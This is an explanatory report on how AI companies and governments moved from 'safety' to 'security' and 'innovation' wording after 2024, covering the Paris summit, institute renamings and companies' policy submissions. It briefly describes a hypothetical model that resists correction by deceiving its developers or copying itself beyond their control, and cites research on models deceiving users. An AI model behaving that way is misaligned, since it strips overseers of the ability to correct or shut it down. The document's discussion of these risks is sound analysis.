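# How AI companies moved from safety language to security and innovation language after 2024

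## What safety, security and innovation meant in AI companies' language before 2025

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2023 and 2024 several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned openly of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. They called their work against it "safety". During 2025 they wrote instead, in many of their texts, about national security, competition with China and innovation. By then the US had a new administration, governments at a summit in Paris had talked more about investment than about danger, and the US AI Safety Institute no longer had "safety" in its name. In 2026 the developers returned to the language of catastrophic risk.

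"Safety" and "security" had no settled meaning even before 2025, which makes it harder to tell why the companies' language changed and whether their conduct changed with it.

### Safety, security and innovation

Broadly, AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from an accident, from misuse or from a system acting against its makers' intentions. Many computer scientists prefer a narrower definition. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two by intent, with safety covering harm that nobody meant and security covering harm from an adversary. They give the example of Alice sending Bob a message over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the computation to see whether the numbers match. This detects errors caused by noise, but an adversary, Eve, could alter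 the message and compute a new checksum, so to protect against her Alice needs a secret key that only she and Bob hold. On this view, misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, is a safety problem because no adversary is involved.

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) define the terms a little differently, with safety as protecting the world from the system and security as protecting the system from attackers. A fault that turns up once in a million uses may be tolerable as an accident, but an attacker who finds out how to trigger it can do so every time. Security engineers therefore plan for the worst case, while safety engineers estimate probabilities. The paper also reports that researchers did not agree on the terms. Some placed security problems inside safety, and others treated safety as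 a part of security. Qi and colleagues worried that academics would campaign for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include security without saying so, and that officials who read the term narrowly would then leave security out.

Security looks like the firmer word. When Axios asked experts for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* in February 2025, they agreed that AI security means protecting models from hacks, data breaches and poisoned training data, and they disagreed about safety. But companies and governments use "security" for more than that:

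- **Model protection** is what those experts had in mind: keeping thieves, spies and disloyal staff away from a model and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- **Hostile use** is the danger that criminals, terrorists or foreign states will use a working model for cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- **National advantage** means keeping one's own country ahead in AI, which in American texts mostly means ahead of China.

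AI security covers protecting models and preventing their hostile use. National advantage is a different goal, and it can conflict with these. A developer that delays a model for two months to test whether it helps terrorists serves the public's security in one sense, but damages it in another if a Chinese competitor gains two months. Companies can therefore cite "national security" to argue for either more testing or less.

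Innovation vocabulary presents AI mainly as opportunity, growth and national leadership, and regulation mainly as an obstacle. The word "innovation" alone is weak evidence of it, since nearly every government text on AI safety from 2023 and 2024 contains the word. The test is whether the writer treats safeguards as necessary for progress or as slowing it.

### A pathogen and a model that resists correction

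One imaginary model gives a person with modest training real help in making a dangerous virus. A second resists correction by deceiving its developers, or copying itself to a computer they don't control, when they try to retrain it or switch it off.

Broad safety language covers both misuse of AI and loss of human control over it. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU addressed both under the heading "Safety" in a statement that the Australian government reproduces with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). One paragraph concerns models that help non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons, and the next concerns models that evade human oversight through deception or by replicating without permission.

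The virus fits security language just as well, perhaps better. It involves an enemy, a weapon and victims, and governments have treated biological weapons as a security matter for decades. The ministers could point to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Protecting the model from theft is also relevant, because a thief who steals the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

The model that resists correction hardly fits. Lin and colleagues analyse a security problem as an asset, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability the adversary can use. Here the asset and the adversary would be the same thing. One can stretch the scheme by treating the model as an untrustworthy insider, and officials have sometimes made room for the idea. In a letter to Parliament about the UK's renamed AI Security Institute, the science ministry, DSIT, allowed that risks might come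 "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. That passage sits near the end of the letter, as a concern for tomorrow. National advantage is a worse fit still, since a model that its own makers can't correct is a reason to slow down, and a race is a reason not to. (One could answer that an uncontrollable model gives no country an advantage. That is true, but it takes an extra step of argument, and the virus needs none.)

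In innovation language, both models sound like smaller problems. The virus becomes a threat to public trust that a targeted safeguard can handle so that adoption continues, and resistance to correction becomes a reliability defect that puts off customers.

A testable implication is that a company that moves from safety wording to security wording will keep discussing biological and cyber risks much as before, but will say less about misalignment or stop mentioning it.

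### What the companies signed in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, the month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI. An online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted Meta's absence. The statement does not specify how AI could cause extinction, so a signatory worried about terrorists and one worried about AI escaping human control could both sign it.

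In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments, public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Eight more firms joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sorts the promises under headings that include "Safety" and "Security". "Safety" covers tests for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, for bias, and for a model's capacity to "self-replicate". "Security" covers the protection of model weights and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. Hostile use therefore counted as safety in 2023, even though the same document calls biological and cyber risks "national security concerns". A company could later move its biological weapons tests from "Safety" to "Security" without changing the tests.

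At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They saw potential for "catastrophic" harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and named both misuse and problems of control. They also asked countries to consider "pro-innovation" regulation. The companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK launched its AI Safety Institute to do such work, and the US was founding its own. Well before anyone in Washington had turned against the word "safety", three of four major developers had yet to give the UK institute the pre-release access they had agreed to, according to a late April 2024 Politico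 report recounted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework that set out how it assesses severe risks, the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the safeguards that keep a model below them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds.

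The companies' own remarks that day varied more than the shared text. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Anthropic's Michael Sellitto called the company "safety-focused". Meta's Nick Clegg wanted safety and innovation to advance together and praised wide access to the technology. Aidan Gomez of Cohere welcomed a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns", including disinformation, data security and bias.

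| Text | Strongest wording for the harm | Hostile use | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | "extinction" | not named | not named |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "significant national security threats" | biological, chemical, radiological, cyber | self-replication only |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "catastrophic" | misuse, with cyber and biotechnology | named |
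| Companies' Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "severe", "intolerable" | "misuse" in general | not named |
| Ministers' Seoul statement, May 2024 | "severe" | chemical and biological weapons | named |

The texts in the table have different authors, and a sentence meant to get public attention will use stronger words than one that lawyers at 16 companies must all accept. The second column is therefore not enough to establish that the language was becoming milder by early 2024. Security language was already becoming more common before the US election. On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the vote, OpenAI published *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*.

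### How counts of words mislead

A better method is to collect everything a company has published and count how often it uses a word. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) did this for OpenAI, using 424 articles published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe" and its variants appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 in 2023, 687 in 2024 and 322 in 2025.

That looks like a fall of 53 per cent in the year the politics changed. But their 2025 stops in July. At the same pace a full year would give about 552, a fall of 20 per cent. And a count says little until someone divides it by the amount of text:

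rate per million words = 1,000,000 × mentions ÷ total words

The table of counts has no yearly word totals, so it doesn't show whether the rate rose or fell. For example, if OpenAI had published a million words in 2024 and was on course for 700,000 in 2025 (both invented totals), the rate would have risen from 687 to about 789 per million. The table's nine words also don't include "security" or "innovation", so it is a poor test of whether either one replaced "safety".

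Word choice also varies with audience. Wilfley and colleagues found some form of "ethics" in 3.8 per cent of the web articles and 17.2 per cent of OpenAI's research publications. If a company publishes fewer papers and more letters to officials one year, its average vocabulary will shift even if nobody there has changed their mind.

Some words also change meaning between texts. "Policy" appears 143 times in the 2017 articles and 122 times in the 2024 articles, but in 2017 it mostly meant the rule by which a machine-learning system picks its next action, so the similar counts don't show a steady interest in government. In the companies' Seoul commitments, "align" refers to keeping risk thresholds consistent with international agreements. A text can also discuss an idea without using the expected word. The Bletchley Declaration does not contain "misalignment", but it mentions "issues of control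 relating to alignment with human intent".

Names and job titles can also distort word counts. The OpenAI article with the most mentions of "ethics" announced a new compliance chief whose old job title at Uber included the word. A more serious distortion comes from the UK AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic listed the institute among the outside bodies that test its models, which added one to the count for "security" but would have counted towards "safety" under the old name.

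Reading by hand avoids some of this. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) labelled sentences in 14 texts by AI leaders according to the attitude to technology each expressed, then compared the totals for and against. The writers often admitted a risk only to introduce more technology as the cure, which a word count would score as talk about risk. However, the sample is small and the results depend heavily on the reader's judgement, and Pérez-Urbina offers the scores only as a guide to where closer reading should start.

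Comparing two versions of the same document, such as a company's safety framework before and after a revision, has the fewest of these problems. The author, audience and purpose stay roughly the same, and anyone can see which sentences were removed and what replaced them.

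## The Paris speech and the renaming of the government safety institutes

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Biden had also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), as NIST noted when the institute published its strategic vision in 2024. Trump signed a replacement order within the week. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and welcomed the reversal.

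AISI stayed open after the administration revoked the order behind it, and it kept its name for another four and a half months. The administration did not explain at the time what it thought of the institute's work. It gave its first long public account of its views on AI in Paris.

### Vance's speech of 11 February 2025

Vice President JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four main points, according to the transcript, *Remarks* (Vance, 2025). First, American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the US the partner of choice for other countries. Second, excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Third, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool of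 censorship. Fourth, policy would favour workers, and AI would make them more productive and "never replace" them.

Vance delivered the speech's best-known line halfway through, in a passage about energy. After complaining that friendly countries were deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids, he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by power plants and chip factories.

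Vance also argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rule would help the public or the incumbent. The argument has some merit, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. Vance pointed to small firms that block European users to avoid the EU's data protection rules. His argument is a reason to examine who gains from a proposed rule, but it does not settle whether the danger is real.

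Vance discussed security mainly in connection with foreign governments. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". His remarks covered model protection, national advantage and hostile use by states. He did not mention terrorists, biological weapons or models that resist their makers' control.

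At the end of the speech, Vance described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre the day before, a weapon he said was dangerous in the wrong hands but could serve liberty in the right ones. He said AI was similar, and that holding back would be the greater mistake. He added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". Commentators on both sides mostly quoted the opening or the line about hand-wringing instead. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that he wanted pro-growth policies "prioritised over safety", which is a fair reading of his emphasis but stronger than anything in the transcript.

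Vance used innovation vocabulary almost throughout the Paris speech. He also said "safety" five times and "security" twice, so a simple count of those two words would misclassify it as a speech about safety.

### A summit that had already changed the subject

The organisers, as well as Vance, turned the summit away from risk. France had renamed it an "Action Summit" and widened it to cover innovation and economic opportunity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk rather than just deprioritised them. The opening speaker told delegates that existential risk was science fiction. Companies' safety frameworks, a centrepiece of the Seoul summit nine months earlier, came up only at events that participants had hastily arranged in hotels around the city. President Macron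 announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political scientist Rob Reich attributed the shift to three causes, none of which depended on the US election: French ambition, the campaign for open-source AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

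European leaders still wanted rules. Von der Leyen told the summit that AI "has to be safe" but also promised to "cut red tape", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. DW reported that Macron, who spoke after Vance had left, also favoured less red tape but defended regulation as necessary for trust.

In the summit's closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the signatories set six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, work, sustainability and international cooperation. They wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments from those meetings. The risks they described were digital divides, energy use, effects on jobs and damage to the reliability of information. They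 did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, all of which ministers had written about in 2023 and 2024.

Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, India and France, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The US and the UK did not.

The US gave no reasons for its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. Ó hÉigeartaigh relayed a Times report that American officials had insisted beforehand that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final statement mentions the UN and the environment but not existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that many people blamed the refusal on the language about diversity and inclusion, but that was speculation.

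The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance, and thought the drafters had not dealt with "harder questions around national security". The minister Twycross (2025) repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government objected to. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

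A country could refuse to sign the statement and still care about danger. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* recounts that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Britain officially objected on similar grounds, saying the statement was too weak on security. That objection is at least consistent with the government's decision three days later to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

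### What Amodei and Altman said

Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to give priority to three subjects: keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, the technology's "growing security risks", and disruption to work.

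In the passage on security, Amodei included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as expected, but also, unusually, "the autonomous risks of powerful AI systems". He cited Anthropic's own research as evidence that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals unless developers train them very carefully. He also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure the risks. The word "safety" occurs once in the statement. Anthropic had therefore moved misalignment under the heading of security without dropping it. This is a counterexample to the expected pattern, though it rests on a single statement written for one occasion.

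Sam Altman of OpenAI told Sky News that Europeans could decide for themselves about regulation, but "they don't have to regulate more". The two best-known incumbents in Paris therefore wanted different things, which complicates Vance's account of large companies seeking safety rules to protect themselves.

### The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign policy officials.

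The institute's original remit is in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that set out four areas for its early evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, meaning help that a model could give to malicious people with cybercrime, chemistry, biology, persuasion or large disinformation campaigns.
- **Societal impacts**, including bias, discrimination, psychological effects, loss of privacy and harm to democracy.
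- **System safety and security**, which meant finding out how easily attackers could break a model's safeguards.
- **Loss of control**, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

In the same paper ministers wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

The UK government's February 2025 announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, kept chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks as the institute's main focus. It added fraud and child sexual abuse images, with a new criminal misuse team working alongside the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

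Those assurances may describe what the staff were doing, but the written remit had included bias in one of its four areas. None of the four covered freedom of speech. The promise not to deal with freedom of speech looks like an answer to American complaints about censorship, which Vance had repeated that week, though no minister gave this as the reason. In the letter to Parliament, DSIT assigned bias to other programmes in the ministry, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

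The government was still publicly concerned about loss of control, but the press release does not mention it, so anyone who read only that would have concluded that the government had dropped the subject. On the same day, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control". He warned that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

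Kyle's speech also used the language of innovation. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that testing would not be a barrier to the market. But he argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that "security and innovation go hand in hand". Unlike Vance, who had presented safety as a distraction from building AI, Kyle treated it as a condition for selling it. The institute's first grant fund under the new name was consistent with what Kyle had said about control. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work that included keeping "oversight and control" of capable systems.

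Anthropic adapted to the new name at once. British ministers announced the renaming together with an agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI in public services. In the press release, Amodei promised to keep working with the "AI Security Institute" to "ensure secure deployment". By 2026 the institute belonged to the Cabinet Office and described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a description that uses neither "safety" nor "security".

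### The US institute becomes CAISI

In March 2025, before the US AISI was renamed, Wired reported that NIST had sent revised instructions to the institute's outside researchers. The new instructions no longer asked for expertise in "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and they asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The change in the agreement's wording is by itself weak evidence about which experiments, if any, researchers stopped, but it closely resembles Vance's third point.

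On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick declared in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He was referring to "censorship and regulations" that, as he saw it, earlier officials had imposed "under the guise of national security". In the next breath he promised that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards". (AISI had never been a regulator, and its agreements with developers were voluntary before and after.)

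The department gave CAISI six tasks. It would write guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. It would look for weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' models. It would coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

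Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, described different priorities in March 2024: reducing the risks of models, and watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real. The institute had also worked with allied governments on common approaches. Its 2024 strategic vision was based on the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". The June 2025 text uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

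| Subject | UK institute, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | kept | kept |
| Bias and fairness | moved to other programmes in the ministry | not among the tasks |
| Watermarking of synthetic content | not among the listed priorities | not among the tasks |
| Loss of control | absent from the press release, prominent in Kyle's speech | not named |
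| Ordinary crime | added, with a new team | not named |
| Foreign models | to test models "wherever they come from" | to search adversaries' models for backdoors and influence |
| Regulation by other countries | no such task | to oppose what it finds burdensome |

The remits differ most over loss of control. The closest item in CAISI's tasks is "covert, malicious behavior", which the department raised as a possibility only for adversaries' systems. On a strict reading, an American model that deceived its developers would fall outside that description. However, the department introduced its list of demonstrable risks with "such as", so CAISI is not barred from studying loss of control.

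### What CAISI did under the new name

CAISI inherited AISI's August 2024 agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and later renegotiated both "to reflect Trump administration priorities", as MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it extended the arrangement to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the government can test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can use these versions to find out what a model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards, which they can't learn from a model that only refuses their requests.

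The number of developers with agreements rose from two to five under an administration whose vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety." Officials now used the term national security testing for the kind of pre-deployment testing that the Bletchley summit had asked for.

CAISI also took up its new task of examining foreign models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it judged less capable, more expensive to use and easier for attackers to hijack than American ones. It also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Such a comparison helps buyers who worry about security, and it also promotes American products. These purposes need not conflict, but promoting American products would have been out of place in an institute devoted only to safety.

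AISI founded the interagency taskforce, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), on 20 November 2024, two weeks after the election and two months before Trump took office. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* already listed aims that included keeping "American leadership in AI development" and stopping adversaries from misusing American innovation. The first members, from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, were to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others. CAISI kept the taskforce, which by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies. National security was a large part of the American institute's work while it still had "safety" in its name, so Lutnick's announcement exaggerated the change.

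CAISI's resources and standing look weaker than its list of agreements suggests. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre also had no basis in statute. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish it in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

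By November 2026 there was still no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that had stopped publishing its research and whose staff were reporting to the White House, which raised doubts about its independence. The end of publication matters a good deal. In late 2024 the American and British institutes had published joint assessments of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so outsiders could see what the government had found. Tests whose results stay inside the government may still protect the public, but nobody outside can check whether they do. (Partners were still publishing: in October 2026 the company Scale released a chemistry benchmark for government agencies, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) linked to "CAISSI", apparently the same centre with an extra letter.)

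### Was "safety" the wrong word?

Some people welcomed the dropping of the word "safety", including R Street, mainly because of concerns about regulation. R Street's analysts argued that layers of cautious rules would weaken Western technology companies and leave the market to autocratic states. This is an argument against certain policies that people had attached to the word rather than against the word itself, since one can accept it and still call biological weapons testing "safety".

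In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), the philosopher and technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy objected to the term "AI safety". He argued that policymakers had adopted it in 2023 because it was malleable enough to cover work on weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation while placating people who feared human extinction. But the term was still associated with AI escaping human control, so the institutes acquired a reputation for "science-fiction fears" even though their staff were doing practical tests. On this account, the British renaming gave the institute a name that fit its work.

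MacCarthy did not oppose testing. He thought the US and UK should have signed the Paris statement, and he hoped institutes "under whatever name" would keep up the pressure on companies. He also warned that it would be unfortunate if governments downgraded the risk of bias along with the risk of extinction. Britain did nearly the opposite of what he wanted. The institute dropped its work on bias, and Kyle called loss of control catastrophic in the speech that announced the new name.

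Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of several AI companies, preferred the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety". In a letter to readers, *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (Ng, 2025), he compared AI to a laptop, which people can use well or badly. He argued that nobody speaks of "laptop safety" because the danger lies in how the laptop is used. He accepted that some products are unsafe because of how they are built, such as an aeroplane that may crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot.

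The argument depends on which of these an AI model resembles. The laptop is a good comparison for deepfake pornography, one of Ng's examples. It works less well for a model that deceives its developers during training, where there may be no irresponsible user. Amodei had claimed evidence of deceptive behaviour that same week, but Ng classed such worries as science fiction. If Ng is right, little is lost by saying "responsible AI", but if he is wrong, the term leaves out the cases where the fault lies in how the model was built.

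People who regretted the change did so for different reasons. Reich thought that governments had demoted safety to "an afterthought" just when company leaders were predicting transformative AI. He also rejected the idea that incumbents advocate safety to protect themselves from competition, arguing that DeepSeek had succeeded anyway. That isn't a strong reply to Vance, because DeepSeek was a Chinese company and the rules Vance feared would have applied to American newcomers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by MacCarthy, made the general objection that "you cannot have innovation without safety."

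The experts Axios interviewed worried that a narrow definition could leave out ordinary harms, such as biased decisions. Chris Sestito, who runs the security company HiddenLayer, feared that the public would come to see AI safety as a dispute about censorship, as had happened with social media. He said that safety also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. But he doubted that the renamings would change much, because he considered everything governments had done so far "largely ineffective anyway". Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which organises outside testing of software, said that British work against child abuse images seemed to be continuing.

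Ó hÉigeartaigh's position is the hardest to classify and perhaps the most useful. He took loss of control as seriously as anyone in the debate and disliked what happened in Paris, but he recommended a narrower focus on security. He argued that broad summits covering extreme risks, diversity and economic growth together would produce weak texts. A process limited to the most advanced models would need fewer rules across society, so it would have a better chance of winning American support. Extending the testing agreements to five developers fits that prediction. The plan's weakness is that security officials may accept the parts about weapons and leave out loss of control, which is roughly what the Commerce Department did on paper.

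None of these people could tell from the name a government chose what the developers would do. Axios expected the clearest signals to come from the companies' decisions about whom to sell to and which flaws to pay outsiders to find. Vance had also mentioned in Paris that the administration was preparing an AI action plan, which soon gave the companies an occasion to choose their own words.

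## What companies told Washington in spring 2025

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for comments on its AI Action Plan on 6 February 2025, five days before Vance spoke in Paris, and accepted them until 15 March. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft all sent submissions. They were answering the same request in the same few weeks, so audience and timing can't explain the differences between their submissions. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate committee, and his testimony can be compared with his first Senate testimony two years earlier.

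In its Federal Register notice (2025), OSTP worded its question in favor of American AI "dominance" and against "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". The companies replied in similar terms. OpenAI opened its submission with a line from Trump's January executive order and quoted Vance in the first paragraph. Google also quoted both men, and ended by looking forward to "an AI-powered golden era of opportunity". Anthropic strongly supported the effort to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership". Companies that want something from a government tend to adopt its language. In 2023, several of the same firms had signed promises that the Biden White House published under the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

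Google went beyond politely echoing the new administration and gave its own opinion on policy. It complained that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and was glad to see this changing.

### Counting "safety"

A few days after the deadline, the technology newsletter Platformer searched four of the submissions for the word "safety". *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that it appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's, never in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. The columnist, Casey Newton, concluded that the companies had heeded Vance's remark about hand-wringing.

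The count of the word "safety" is almost right. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains it once, in a request that government scientists work on "safety benchmarks". But OpenAI (2025) used it three times, once in the institute's name and twice in a single item about foreign regulation. Anthropic (2025) also used it three times, twice for the American and British institutes and once in a footnote citing the *International AI Safety Report*. Platformer, which got Meta's text from the company, is the only source for Meta's zero. It gave no figure for Microsoft.

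| Submission | Length | "Safety", by Platformer's count | "Safety" in the text | "National security" in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 pages | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Google | 12 pages | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 10 pages | only in the institute's name | 3, all in names | 23 |

These corrections are small and Platformer's main point still holds, but the ranking is odd. OpenAI and Anthropic tie at three. Excluding the names of institutes and reports, OpenAI has two, Google one and Anthropic none, which would imply that Anthropic cared least if the count measured concern. Anthropic's submission was also the shortest of the three and had the most mentions of "national security".

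OpenAI didn't express much concern either in its two real uses of the word "safety". Both appear in a list of ways to win markets in friendly countries. OpenAI wanted Washington to represent American companies in "safety and security standards bodies" and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". It treated safety here mainly as a matter of foreign regulation, which American diplomats should try to keep light.

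### What the companies asked for

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted the government to be able to test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They disagreed about whether a developer should be free to refuse testing.

OpenAI proposed a partnership on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps run by a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute that would serve as the companies' single "front door" to the federal government. Companies that joined would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability, including exemption from some state laws. Google also wanted voluntary evaluations, led by the Commerce Department and NIST. It also proposed "home government" testing, in which other countries would accept American test results instead of running their own tests. This would spare companies repeated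 testing abroad, but a mistake in the American tests would go uncorrected in every market.

Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and to have NIST develop "comprehensive national security evaluations" with the intelligence agencies. It was the only one of the three companies to consider mandatory testing, writing that developers like itself "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them. It wanted the government to build the capacity to gather that evidence before deciding. On the same page, Anthropic reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to support parts of biological weapons development, so by its own account the condition for requiring tests was close to being met.

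OpenAI's list included a suggestion that the government check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and in June Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave CAISI nearly the same job. Officials may have taken the idea from OpenAI, but the timing isn't strong evidence that they did. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January had already drawn wide attention to Chinese models, and Anthropic also wanted tests of any powerful system, "foreign or domestic".

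#### State laws and liability

OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for federal preemption, meaning a national law that would override state AI rules. OpenAI cited 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. Anthropic did not raise the subject in its submission.

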